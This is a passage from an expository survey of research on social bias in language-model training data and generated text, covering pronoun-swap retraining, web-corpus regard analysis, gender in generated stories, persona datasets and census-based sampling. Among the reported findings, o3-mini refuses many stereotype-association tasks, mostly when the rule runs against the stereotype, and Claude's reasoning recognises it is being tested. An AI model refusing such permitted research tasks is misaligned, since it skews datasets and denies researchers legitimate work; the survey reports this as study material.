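Because Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns everywhere, their experiment can't show which ones mattered. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested a narrower hypothesis, that a model links a profession to a gender because of the pronouns in documents that mention the profession. The experiment, which appears in a revised version of the paper, used OLMo 2, a newer family of open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It had three steps:

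1. Select the WinoBias items on which the model showed a bias at a chosen checkpoint, with separate sets for male and female stereotypes.
2. Search the text that the model read just before that checkpoint for documents that mention the professions in those items.
3. Swap the gender of the pronouns in those documents, then repeat that part of training from the previous checkpoint.

The experiments measured the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. In "The mover greeted the librarian and asked her where the books were", the pronoun refers to the librarian. It still does if "him" replaces "her", so a model that relied on the meaning of the sentence would do equally well with both. If a model identifies the right person in 80 per cent of the stereotyped sentences and 60 per cent of the others, the 20-point gap measures how much the stereotype influences its answers.

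| Model | Stereotype targeted | Test items | Documents changed (%) | Tokens changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Male | 82 | 12.1 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Female | 91 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Male | 29 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Female | 18 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

The swaps narrowed the gap, even though they changed less than 1 per cent of the tokens in a short stretch of early training. They did not account for all the bias. The result is also imprecise, especially for the larger model. With 18 test items, one answer changes the accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

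Nadkarni and colleagues found that training the same model twice on identical text gave different results, which they attribute to the way the work is spread across many GPUs. They therefore repeated the runs on both the original and the edited text and compared the averages. Without the repeated original runs, the swap could have looked more effective than it was, because items chosen for showing a bias at one checkpoint tend to show less of it in any new run.

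Their experiments on facts suggest where the remaining bias might come from. To test how a model learns that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they replaced the documents that mention both names. Accuracy on the affected facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentions either name prevented the learning completely, but this meant replacing 17 to 44 per cent of the documents. When only the documents with both names were replaced, the models may have learned part of each fact from earlier text, or by combining documents that each mention one of the names. A model could also link librarians with women indirectly, for example from documents that connect women with books and books with librarians.

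### Regard for groups in Common Crawl

We can learn little from pronoun swaps about bias involving race, religion or nationality, because much of that bias lies in how texts describe people. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured such descriptions in Common Crawl, the collection of web pages most widely used for pretraining.

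They began with 97 keywords for groups, such as "Asian", "Muslim" and "blind". A keyword search alone would also find Asian cuisine and blind dates, so they trained a small classifier to recognise when a keyword refers to a person. A second classifier labelled the regard for that person as positive, neutral or negative. They trained both on labels from Mixtral, a larger language model, whose biases may have affected the results. They applied the classifiers to up to 100,000 sentences per group, drawn from more than 3 million English documents.

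To find the words associated with each group, they first computed a frequency score for word w and group a:

frequency score = p(w | a) ÷ average of p(w | group) over all groups of the same kind

A score of 3 means the word is three times as likely in a sentence about this group as in sentences about racial groups on average. But the highest-scoring words for "Arab" were mostly names such as "Palestinian" and "Lebanon", which reveal little about stereotypes. The team therefore added a second ratio, which is high when the word and the group occur together mainly in sentences with a particular regard, and used the smaller of the two as the final score. The top words for "Arab" then included "terrorist" and "bomb" for negative regard, and "generosity" and "hospitality" for positive regard. For nationalities, the top 500 words under the new score contained 1.6 to 1.9 times as many stereotypes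 from a published list as the top 500 by frequency alone.

Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the highest share of negative descriptions, at more than 20 per cent. Typical words in these sentences were "supremacist" and "racists". A model trained on this text won't necessarily invent unpleasant white characters, because writers often mention that someone is white only when race is part of the story, as in a report of a racist attack. Most white people in the corpus probably appear without the label. Negative regard also covers very different kinds of sentence. For Black people, typical words included "cops", "shot" and "breathe", which suggests that many of the sentences are about victims of police violence.

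Udagawa and colleagues then deleted negative sentences until they made up at most 1 per cent of the sentences about each group. For a group with 20 per cent negative sentences, this means deleting about 96 per cent of them. The probability of "supremacist" in a sentence about white people fell to 19 per cent of its earlier value. For Arabs, "terrorist" fell to 46 per cent of its earlier probability and "assaults" to 26 per cent, while "generosity" and "hospitality" rose to as much as 112 per cent.

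Because of the cost, the team did not train a model on the balanced text. The pronoun experiments make it plausible that the deletions would change a model's associations, but the size of the change is unknown. The deletions would probably also do some harm. One of the printed examples that the method would tend to delete is a news report about three white men who made racist comments while assaulting someone. A model trained on few such reports may learn less about racist violence. The toxicity filters described earlier similarly removed ordinary text about minorities.

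### Bias that word counts do not predict

If models simply copied the frequencies in their training text, a developer could predict bias by counting words. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. The English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't specify the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation needs either the feminine "diventata" or the masculine "diventato". The systems were trained on a single public dataset, so the team could count both forms of every such word. On average, the masculine form made up 68 to 71 per cent of occurrences, depending on the language.

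A system that chose between a word's masculine and feminine forms only by how often each appears in the data would always choose the more common one. Yet when the main system produced a feminine form, it was the rarer form of that word in 86 to 92 per cent of cases. This is less surprising given that most of the words are mainly masculine in the data and the system could also use the speaker's voice. Masking the most influential parts of the recordings changed the gender of the translated word in 37 to 47 per cent of cases.

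The team also removed the audio and measured the probabilities from the decoder alone, the part of the system that writes the translation. The decoder gave masculine forms an average probability of 74 to 81 per cent, higher than their share of the training data. The masculine form "diventato", for example, had a share of 57 per cent in the data and a probability of 85 per cent from the decoder. The decoder had apparently learned that masculine forms are more common overall and applied this even to words with similar masculine and feminine counts. A different type of system trained on the same dataset had a masculine preference of only 63 to 64 per cent without audio, below the share in the data. The amplification therefore depends on the model's design as well as on the text.

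A simple formula from statistics illustrates why a general rule can override the count for one word. Suppose 70 per cent of all gendered words in a corpus are masculine, and an estimate for each word gives this overall rate the weight of 20 extra examples:

estimate = (masculine uses + 20 × 0.7) ÷ (all uses + 20)

A word with one masculine use out of four gets an estimate of 15 ÷ 24, or about 63 per cent masculine, although only 25 per cent of its uses are masculine. A word with 1,000 masculine uses out of 4,000 has the same share, but its estimate is about 25 per cent. Language models don't use this formula, but training adjusts them to predict the text well, and for a rare word the general pattern can predict the text better than a few examples.

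Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, looked for bias where no single word should cause it. They used the Pile, the corpus behind Pythia, to calculate how strongly each word leans towards one gender:

δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. The team collected sentences in which every word had a δ close to zero, such as "We appreciate that she's here", and paired each with a version containing "he". They counted a model as neutral on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The 28 models they tested were neutral on only 9 to 41 per cent of the pairs. A stricter limit on δ changed these percentages by at most 1.3 percentage points in the main set of short sentences.

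Belem and colleagues conclude that gender-related words are not the only source of bias, and that the bias may not be a simple effect of the pretraining data. But their filter does not remove the effect of one pronoun being more common overall. Suppose "he" is twice as common as "she" in the whole corpus, and "appreciate" occurs near "he" 2,000 times and near "she" 1,000 times. The word matches the overall ratio, so its δ is zero and it passes the filter. A model that reproduced these counts would still make "he" twice as probable as "she" and fail the test of neutrality. Part of the measured bias could therefore be the same general masculine default that Conti and colleagues found.

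That can't be the whole explanation, because the models leaned in different directions. Across the pairs of short sentences, MPT 30B favoured "she" more often than "he" by 58 percentage points, while Mixtral 8x7B favoured "he" more often by 52 points. On the WinoBias sentences that passed the filter, the larger models all favoured "he" by more than 40 points. ChatGPT wrote the short sentences and may have left patterns in them that favour one pronoun. The filter also checks words one at a time, whereas a language model responds to combinations of words.

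The bias a model learns also depends on chance. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in missing words. They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions. Across five BERT training runs with different random seeds, the scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.6. The scores also kept changing after the models had stopped improving, and those for common professions were no more stable than those for rare ones. A single trained model can therefore be a misleading guide to the bias its corpus tends to produce.

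### From corpus to dataset

The two pronoun experiments show that the training text is a cause of gender bias, since changing only the pronouns changed the models' answers. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that a cause in this sense need not be the only one, and that changing it need not remove the behaviour completely. The experiments also don't show how much bias a given word count will produce. If nine in ten nurses in a corpus are women, the generator may make 80 per cent of its nurses women, or 98 per cent, depending on its design, the general patterns it has learned, its post-training and the rest of the prompt. Developers who want to know p(z | instruction) have to generate a sample and count.

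Most of these developers can't retrain their generator, but they can apply the swap to the text it produces. Changing the gender in 480 randomly chosen biographies of women from the earlier set of 980 female and 20 male nurses would produce 500 of each. Unlike a request for 500 men and 500 women, this would also spread the descriptions evenly, because nearly all the biographies of men would have started as biographies of women. If the generator tends to describe female nurses as kind, the student's training data would now include kind nurses of both genders. The developers would have to change names, titles and words such as "mother" along with the pronouns, and check for details that no longer fit, such as a man on maternity leave.

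## What current models write when gender or group is left open

The pretraining text only partly explains what a model writes, because post-training also changes its output. Developers now train models to avoid stereotypes, and the models do well on multiple-choice tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7 per cent on BBQ, as Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) note in *StereoTales*. But BBQ's questions are about people who have already been described. A model writing a story has to invent the people, and recent audits of such stories have found large skews.

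### Seven animals of unstated gender

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to complete a story about a talking animal in up to three sentences. A typical prompt was "... and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving, ...". They chose animals partly because writers stereotype animal characters more strongly than human characters. They also expected that developers had not trained their models for this case.

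The prompts combined seven animals with four settings: a farm, a kitchen, a river and a store. Each model wrote 50 stories per combination at each temperature, or 1,400 stories per temperature. Five models ran at three temperatures and a sixth, Claude, ran at two, for a total of 23,800 stories.

The team inferred each animal's gender from its pronouns. Because "she" might refer to a farmer instead of the bear, they used FastCoref, a program that works out which words refer to the same character. Its labels matched their own on about 95 per cent of 200 stories. It was least accurate when it labelled an animal feminine, and was wrong one time in five. If the same errors remain in the full set, the true share of feminine animals is nearer 1.7 per cent than the reported 2.2.

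Masculine animals appeared in 40.6 per cent of the stories. Another 38.2 per cent used neutral pronouns, nearly always "it", and 19 per cent repeated "the pig" or "the bird" instead of using a pronoun. The team compared these with stories by 1,327 people who had completed almost the same prompt for The Pudding, a data journalism outlet. Of the human stories, 39.9 per cent had a masculine animal and 13.4 per cent a feminine one.

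| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun (%) | Masculine (%) | Feminine (%) | Feminine share of gendered animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 21.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| All six models | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
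| All six models, river only | 65.6 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| People, river only | 46.7 | 39.9 | 13.4 | 25.1 |

The models differed widely, even those from the same developer. GPT-5.1 made 65.2 per cent of its animals masculine, compared with 40.2 per cent for the older GPT-4o. Mistral wrote nine feminine animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. Temperature made little difference across the tested range of 0.5 to 1.25, so developers can't expect to get more female characters by raising it slightly.

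The human respondents saw only the river prompt, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories. In those stories, the models wrote fewer masculine animals than people did, on average, and about a fifth as many feminine ones. The shortage of female characters therefore remains when the setting is the same, but the overall figures for masculine animals, 40.6 and 39.9 per cent, are similar partly by coincidence, because the models' figure includes other settings.

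### Does neutrality erase female characters?

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers train models, as a safeguard, to avoid gender when a prompt doesn't state it. They argue that this leads to fiction in which animals are neutral or male and hardly ever female. They would rather have models spread the genders more evenly across characters.

Their argument combines two effects, which a simple product can separate:

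feminine share = share of animals with a gender × feminine share of those animals

The feminine share of all animals is the share given a gender multiplied by the feminine share of those. For people this is 0.533 × 0.251, or 13.4 per cent, and for the models' river stories it is 0.344 × 0.081, or 2.8 per cent. If the models had stayed as neutral as they were but divided the animals they gendered as people did, their feminine share would have been 0.344 × 0.251, or 8.6 per cent. If they had assigned a gender as often as people but kept their own division, it would have been 0.533 × 0.081, or 4.3 per cent. On this calculation, the preference for "he" among gendered animals lowered the feminine share more than neutrality did.

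The differences between models also suggest that neutrality alone doesn't explain the lack of female characters. OLMo 3 was by far the most neutral, yet its gendered animals were feminine nearly as often as those written by people. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral, so it should have had the most feminine animals if neutrality were the only cause, but it had almost none.

Neutral wording could still explain the lower feminine share if it replaces a larger share of "she" than of "he". Suppose a model would have written 60 masculine and 20 feminine animals in 100 stories, and training then turned 15 of each into "it". The feminine share of gendered animals would fall from 25 per cent (20 of 80) to 10 per cent (5 of 50). The results for individual animals fit this account. In the river stories, the models avoided gender for 88.6 per cent of cats, the animal people most often made feminine, compared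 with 52.7 per cent in the human answers. For dogs, the models avoided gender less often than people did (35.9 against 43.3 per cent).

None of this establishes that post-training is the cause. The six models also differ in their pretraining data and design. "It" is an ordinary English pronoun for an animal, and nearly half of the human answers avoided gender too. Explaining the results by a safeguard also partly conflicts with expecting no special training for animal stories, although a general habit learned for human characters could carry over to animals. In a University of Washington (2026) news article, Walsh calls the explanation a hypothesis and points out that outsiders can't look inside most of these models.

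The human figures are a rough baseline. The Pudding recruited respondents by email and social media, with a chance to win merchandise, and 56 per cent of those who gave their gender were women or girls. Its readers may think about gender more than most people, so 13.4 per cent may be too high for the general public. The stories were also limited to three sentences. In longer ones, some of the animals without a pronoun would probably get one, but the experiment can't show which.

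### What post-training changes

A better test would run the same prompts on one model before and after each stage of post-training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) does this with stories about occupations, following OLMo 3 from pretraining through fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The paper also finds that the example answers themselves link most of 15 selected occupations mainly with men. Post-training data can therefore carry its own skew, in addition to any the model learned in pretraining.

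One training stage can reduce one bias and increase another. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared OLMo checkpoints on hiring decisions. Fine-tuning on example answers worsened the age bias, while a small racial difference in the pretrained model's decisions disappeared. The two later stages hardly changed the age bias. Fine-tuning also made the model's decisions depend more on candidates' education and experience, so a developer could not simply skip it. The result comes from a single family of models.

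In stories about human workers, models now often write too many women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had ten models write about 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in five. All ten models wrote a lower proportion of men than US labour statistics or people's stereotypes would suggest. This fits the idea that developers have paid attention to occupations but not to animals, and it counts against a general claim that current training removes women from fiction.

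*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that post-training increases women's presence in occupational texts without removing stereotyped associations. Other work it reviews found that post-trained models favour female and Black job applicants but disadvantage applicants with disabilities, and that both effects are much weaker before post-training. Models also show little open prejudice when a prompt names a person's race, but much more when African-American English is the only clue to race.

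This last pattern suggests that post-training teaches models to react to explicit mentions of a group. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In its tests, models matched the words "black" and "white" with negative words, and an unbiased model would choose each about half the time. The pretrained model chose "black" 64.1 per cent of the time and the post-trained model 91.4 per cent, even though post-training had reduced openly biased answers. When the prompts included names associated with a race, the biased share fell to 38.5 per cent. The paper concludes that the post-trained model takes "black" to mean the colour, so the training against racial bias has no effect. If so, some of the 91.4 per cent may reflect the negative uses of black as a colour in English rather than a view of Black people.

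Writing a gender into each instruction, in chosen proportions, avoids two problems with neutral text. If the recruitment firm's biographies of nurses contained no names or pronouns, its classifier could not learn from them that "she" predicts "nurse". But when the classifier later processed real biographies containing "she", the word's effect on the label would depend only on pretraining. Incomplete neutrality is worse. With the proportions from the animal stories, 1,000 biographies would include 572 neutral subjects, 406 men and 22 women, so nearly all the gendered text used to train a student model would be about men.

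### Harmful associations in ten languages

Le Jeune and colleagues tested whether skews of this kind extend beyond gender and English. They prompted 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one of 79 details about the main character, such as "Muslim", "retired" or "low income", and placed the character in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. It then asked for a story of about 200 words that revealed other details of the character's background. Each model wrote 2,844 stories per language, one for each combination of detail and situation, or about 654,000 across all models and languages.

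Three smaller models then read every story and recorded the character's age, religion, occupation and 16 other attributes. They left an attribute blank if they disagreed or the text gave no clear evidence. In a check of 30 stories, their labels contradicted the researchers' labels on 4.8 per cent of attributes, and they left blank another 8.7 per cent that the researchers could infer.

The team looked for pairs of details that occurred together more often than chance would explain. For a fixed detail a and another detail b, they computed

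lift = p(b | a) ÷ p(b)

If 4 per cent of all characters are Jewish but 12 per cent of those in finance are, the lift is 3. The team kept pairs that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. Including the results for individual languages, this gave 1,580 associations. The team showed the pairs, without the stories, to 247 people in the UK. About eight of them rated each pair, and the team called it harmful if the median answer to "does this reinforce a harmful stereotype?" was at least 4 out of 5.

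All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside around 200 harmless ones such as children being students. Every model wrote non-binary characters who worked in the arts unusually often, and in the output of 12 models, characters in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that users rated more highly tended to produce a slightly higher number of harmful associations.

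The totals need careful interpretation because the list of harmful associations mixes prejudice with ordinary correlations. The list includes links between poor health and disability and between low income and little education. All 23 models produced both links, and most raters thought both were common in real life. The raters did not think the link between finance and being Jewish was common. A developer who wanted realistic stories would have reason to keep the first two links and remove the third.

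The lift threshold also hides many gender skews. If half of all characters are women, an occupation would have to be entirely female to reach a lift of 2. With the threshold, only three models associated women with administrative jobs. When the team dropped it to compare languages, the association appeared in all ten.

Many other associations depended on the language of the prompt. About half of the harmful associations each model produced appeared in only one or two languages. For example, English stories tended to describe Latin American immigrants as less educated, while stories linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages connected with developing countries. Characters' origins also varied with the language. In Spanish stories, 66.7 per cent of characters with an identifiable origin were from Latin America and 9.3 per cent were European. A developer who checks only the English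 text in a bilingual dataset therefore learns little about bias in the other language.

Telling the models to write "with a focus on fairness and objectivity" had no measurable effect. An instruction not to rely on stereotypes reduced the number of associations found in at least two models from 393 to 327. Harmful associations fell from 94 to 81, but that drop was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Instructions alone did not reliably correct the bias, as was also the case with GPT-4's invented patients.

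A developer also can't rely on a model to filter out the harmful stories, because the models' harm ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62). The models underestimated harm in associations involving age, religion, education, income and immigration, and overestimated it for gender. Education and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations, so a model used as a filter would be too lenient on attributes where filtering matters most.

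Most of the authors work at Giskard, which LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) describes as an AI security specialist. Such a company has a commercial interest in showing that every model needs testing. The team published its stories, ratings and code, so others can repeat the analysis with different thresholds or raters. Repeating it would be worthwhile because nine in ten raters were White and all lived in the UK, so they may have missed stereotypes that are obvious elsewhere.

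### Longer reasoning when a pairing breaks a stereotype

A model's final text might look fair even if the model processes stereotyped and unstereotyped material differently. In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) argues that audits should cover this processing as well. This is possible with reasoning models because they write intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can count the tokens in those steps.

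*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapts the Implicit Association Test by counting a model's reasoning tokens instead of timing people's reactions. The model first received lists of men's and women's names and of words for career and family. The prompt then told it to assign men to career and women to family, or the reverse, and to classify a single name, such as "Steve". In the paper's example, the model used 64 reasoning tokens when the rule matched the stereotype and 192 when it did not. Lai's research group, the Diversity Science Lab, reports that *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted the paper in July 2026.

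They repeated this with ten sets of associations, most from experiments that Caliskan and colleagues had adapted for word embeddings, and 20 wordings of the prompt. Each model answered 12,920 times. OpenAI's o3-mini used significantly more tokens for the unstereotyped rule in nine of the ten tests, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b in eight, and Qwen 3 8B in all ten. For o3-mini, the average increase was 53 per cent.

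Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on gender and race, using more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Its reasoning often identified the test, and the abbreviation "IAT" appeared there 1,672 times. Lee and Lai attribute the reversal to safety training but could not explain it from the content of the reasoning. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

The extra tokens are not necessarily a sign of prejudice, because all five models also used more of them to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. This suggests that any unusual rule makes a model check its answer more carefully. The human test has a similar problem. *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used implicit bias test* (Dolan, 2026) describes an analysis of 109,000 sessions suggesting that scores depend more on people's efforts to avoid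 mistakes than on automatic associations.

Longer reasoning may even help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that switching reasoning on reduced implicit bias in the answers by up to 91 per cent in some settings, though the effect varied by model and topic. Lee and Lai worry that the extra effort could make reasoning worse when facts contradict a stereotype, but they did not test this. They asked models to follow a rule, so their experiment can't establish whether a model that reasons for longer about a female executive would write fewer of them.

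The extra tokens could affect a student model only if the dataset includes the reasoning, as SYNTH does. Refusals are a more immediate concern. Of o3-mini's 761 refusals, nearly all in the tests on race, 85 per cent came when the rule went against the stereotype. A developer who discarded refusals as failed outputs would lose about 647 unstereotyped answers and 114 stereotyped ones. For Claude, by contrast, 84 per cent of refusals came when the rule matched the stereotype.

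### What a count of men and women would miss

A simple count that reported neutral characters separately would catch the worst skew in the animal stories. It would show 41 per cent male, 2 per cent female and 57 per cent neutral. Reporting only the female share might suggest that the other 98 per cent were male, while reporting only the neutral share would hide the gap between male and female characters.

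For stories about workers, the developer has to count men and women within each occupation, because opposite imbalances can cancel out in the total. If 90 of 100 engineers are men and 90 of 100 nurses are women, the total is 100 of each. The developer also has to count within each personality trait. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that stereotypically male traits in a prompt increased the existing gender imbalance, while stereotypically female ones reduced it. Varying characters' traits can therefore unintentionally change their gender too.

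Balanced gender counts within each occupation do not show whether other groups are balanced. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), models wrote stories covering 25 occupations with a gender difference of only about 2 per cent, but differences between ethnic groups, and between combinations of gender and ethnicity, were above 10 per cent. A male-female count would also miss the Jewish financiers of *StereoTales*, and it has no category for the non-binary artists. Reading the stories one by one would not help much, because a single story about a Jewish banker is unremarkable and the pattern appears only when religion is tabulated against occupation.

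A developer can build such tables for any attributes that matter to the student's task, much as Le Jeune and colleagues did, but should compare the percentages as well as the lift so that gender skews remain visible. Rare groups need larger samples. If 1 per cent of characters are Jewish and 5 per cent work in finance, a set of 2,000 stories would be expected to contain one Jewish financier by chance, and three would already be a lift of 3. In 100,000 stories the expected number is 50, and 150 would be hard to attribute to chance. The developer should also make separate tables for each language, and compare the counts before and after filtering in case refusals or a judge's scores removed some groups more than others.

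In dialogues, developers also need to count men and women separately for each role, because equal totals can hide an imbalance between roles. A set of 1,000 conversations, each between a male doctor and a female patient, has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, but no woman in it gives medical advice.

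## Synthetic personas: invented by a model or drawn from a census

Developers can find a skew by counting characters only after they have generated the text. Many try to prevent the skew by adding a persona, a short description of a person, to each prompt. The persona might be a user who asks a question, a character in a story or a respondent in a survey.

One persona description changes several features of a text at once. A 62-year-old retired electrician and a 24-year-old graduate student would probably ask a bank about different things, in different words and with different knowledge of how banks work. AttrPrompt would need separate attributes for topic, wording and knowledge. According to NVIDIA's 2026 guide *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, asking for 10,000 customer queries without personas produces variations on the same few kinds of customer.

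In 2024, Tencent AI Lab created Persona Hub, a collection of one billion personas derived from web data. *Polypersona* (2025), which adapts some of these personas into survey respondents, lists uses for Persona Hub ranging from mathematics and logic problems to video game characters.

Personas from the web are varied, but they don't follow the make-up of any population, and they leave out many details about the person. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, searched one million Persona Hub descriptions for those that gave both a clear sex and one of four occupations, and found only 1,591. For example, "a physics teacher who collects maps" doesn't specify the teacher's gender, so the generator fills it in.

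### People inferred from a personality test

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had models invent whole personas from answers to a personality test. The test has 24 yes-or-no questions and measures extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism and the tendency to give socially desirable answers. GPT-4o had filled in all 826 tests the team used, so no real people were involved.

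Five models each generated a description of the person who might have given each set of answers, including age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and location. The team repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

| Model | Women (%) | Men (%) | Non-binary (%) | White (%) | Conservative (%) | Progressive (%) | Christian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 3.8 |
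| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 62.0 | 0.6 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 44.8 | 29.2 | 99.0 | 0.1 | 34.6 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | 77.9 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 42.9 | 37.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 32.6 | 65.4 | 76.3 |

Answers to a personality test don't determine someone's gender or race, so no single mix of genders and races is correct. But all five models received the same answers, so the variation in the share of women, from 0 to 91 per cent, must come from the models.

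The models agreed in other respects. Their personas averaged 28 to 32 years old, lived mostly in large US cities and tended to work in fields that require a degree, such as finance, technology and research. Black people never made up more than 1 per cent of a model's personas, and no persona was Muslim or Jewish. The political skew varied more, as three models wrote almost only centrists and progressives, while the two Llama models also wrote many conservatives.

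The team then changed the answers so that every test had the highest possible score for one trait. Maximum neuroticism had moderate effects. For example, the share of women among Claude's personas rose from 88 to 98 per cent, which fits human studies in which women score higher on this trait.

Maximum psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour, had much larger effects. The non-binary share rose from 29 to 89 per cent with GPT-4o and from 3 to 97 per cent with Claude. Nearly all of these personas were also LGBTQ+. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of men rose instead, from 78 to 94 per cent, and no Christians remained. All five models wrote more progressives and no conservatives.

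Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism with LGBTQ+ identity, and they worry that the models treat a minority identity as a sign of disorder. The exact figures matter less than the mechanism, because no real population would consist of 826 people with the maximum score and all five models are now old. A developer who varies personality to make characters more diverse may also change their gender, religion and politics.

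### From official figures to a written person

Census-based sampling reverses the order. A program first draws the demographic details from official statistics, and a language model then writes a person to fit them. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, the best-known collection of this kind, uses four steps:

1. Draw a personality. The program draws a score for each of five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. It replaces each score with a short description, so an openness score of 60 becomes a line about curiosity and an interest in art.
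2. Draw the demographics. A probabilistic graphical model, which is a set of linked probability tables, supplies details such as age, sex, place, education, marital status and occupation.
3. Write the background. A language model receives these details and writes the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies.
4. Write the personas. A second request turns the background into nine short descriptions of the same person, for example as a worker, a patient and a traveller.

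The links between the tables in the second step keep the details consistent. If the program drew every attribute separately, it could produce a three-year-old surgeon. With links, it might draw a place, then an age and sex from the figures for that place, and so on:

p(person) = p(place) × p(age, sex | place) × p(education | age, sex, place) × p(occupation | education, age, sex, place)

Official sources rarely publish a table for the last factor with all its conditions, so the designers usually have to drop some of the conditions and assume they make no difference.

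According to NVIDIA, the personality scores follow the same bell curve for everyone, so a high neuroticism score can't make a persona female, as it did with Claude. But this also removes real differences, including the way personality changes with age. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which also has a language model fill in basic profiles drawn from census data, uses those age trends to test how realistic an invented population is. The population matched the trends better as the profiles became more detailed.

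### Size, uses and NVIDIA's claims

*Nemotron-Personas-USA* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a dataset of 6 million American personas with more than 560 occupations. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the software behind the dataset, gives its size as one million records. NVIDIA probably got the larger figure by counting each description of the same person separately, as it does for its South Korean dataset.

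By August 2026 the collection had ten regional datasets in 15 language or script editions. The regions have about 2.4 billion people in total and include the United States, Japan, India, South Korea, Brazil, Singapore, France and Belgium.

NVIDIA uses these personas at many points in training its Nemotron models. For Nemotron 3 Super, one language model played a user with a sampled persona while another acted as the assistant and used software tools for the user. The team also joined persona records into very long training texts and added personas to logic problems. Outside NVIDIA, the research institute Ai2 generated about 220,000 instruction examples from the US personas for each training mixture of OLMo 3 Think.

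Greco and colleagues write that official statistics reduce skew in the personas and can help mitigate bias. They found that a language model without the statistical step produced personas that did not reflect the age distribution of the United States, or the way education varies with place and sex. They report no test of whether a model trained on text from personas based on official statistics treats social groups more fairly. They acknowledge that sampling does not guarantee a match with a real population, and that later quality filters can upset the balance by removing rare cases or text in dialect.

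### Correct totals, wrong combinations

A dataset can match every official total and still combine attributes wrongly. Suppose a population of 1,000 workers includes 500 women and 100 nurses, and 90 of the nurses are women. A synthetic dataset with 500 women and 100 nurses matches both totals even if only 50 of its nurses are women.

Bae looked for errors of this kind in NVIDIA's dataset of one million South Korean adults. According to its documentation, sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation with no interactions among them. Sex, age and province individually matched official figures closely. Two combinations, first names by birth year and marital status by sex, also matched closely, but three other combinations did not.

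| Group | Share measured | Official figure (%) | Dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operators | Women | 9.7 | 29.3 |
| Craft workers | Women | 11.1 | 24.9 |
| Managers | Women | 18.8 | 39.5 |
| Clerical workers | Women | 52.8 | 40.9 |
| Graduates in education | In professional jobs | 83.0 | 40.2 |
| Men in their early twenties | On active military service | 26 to 29 | 1.1 |

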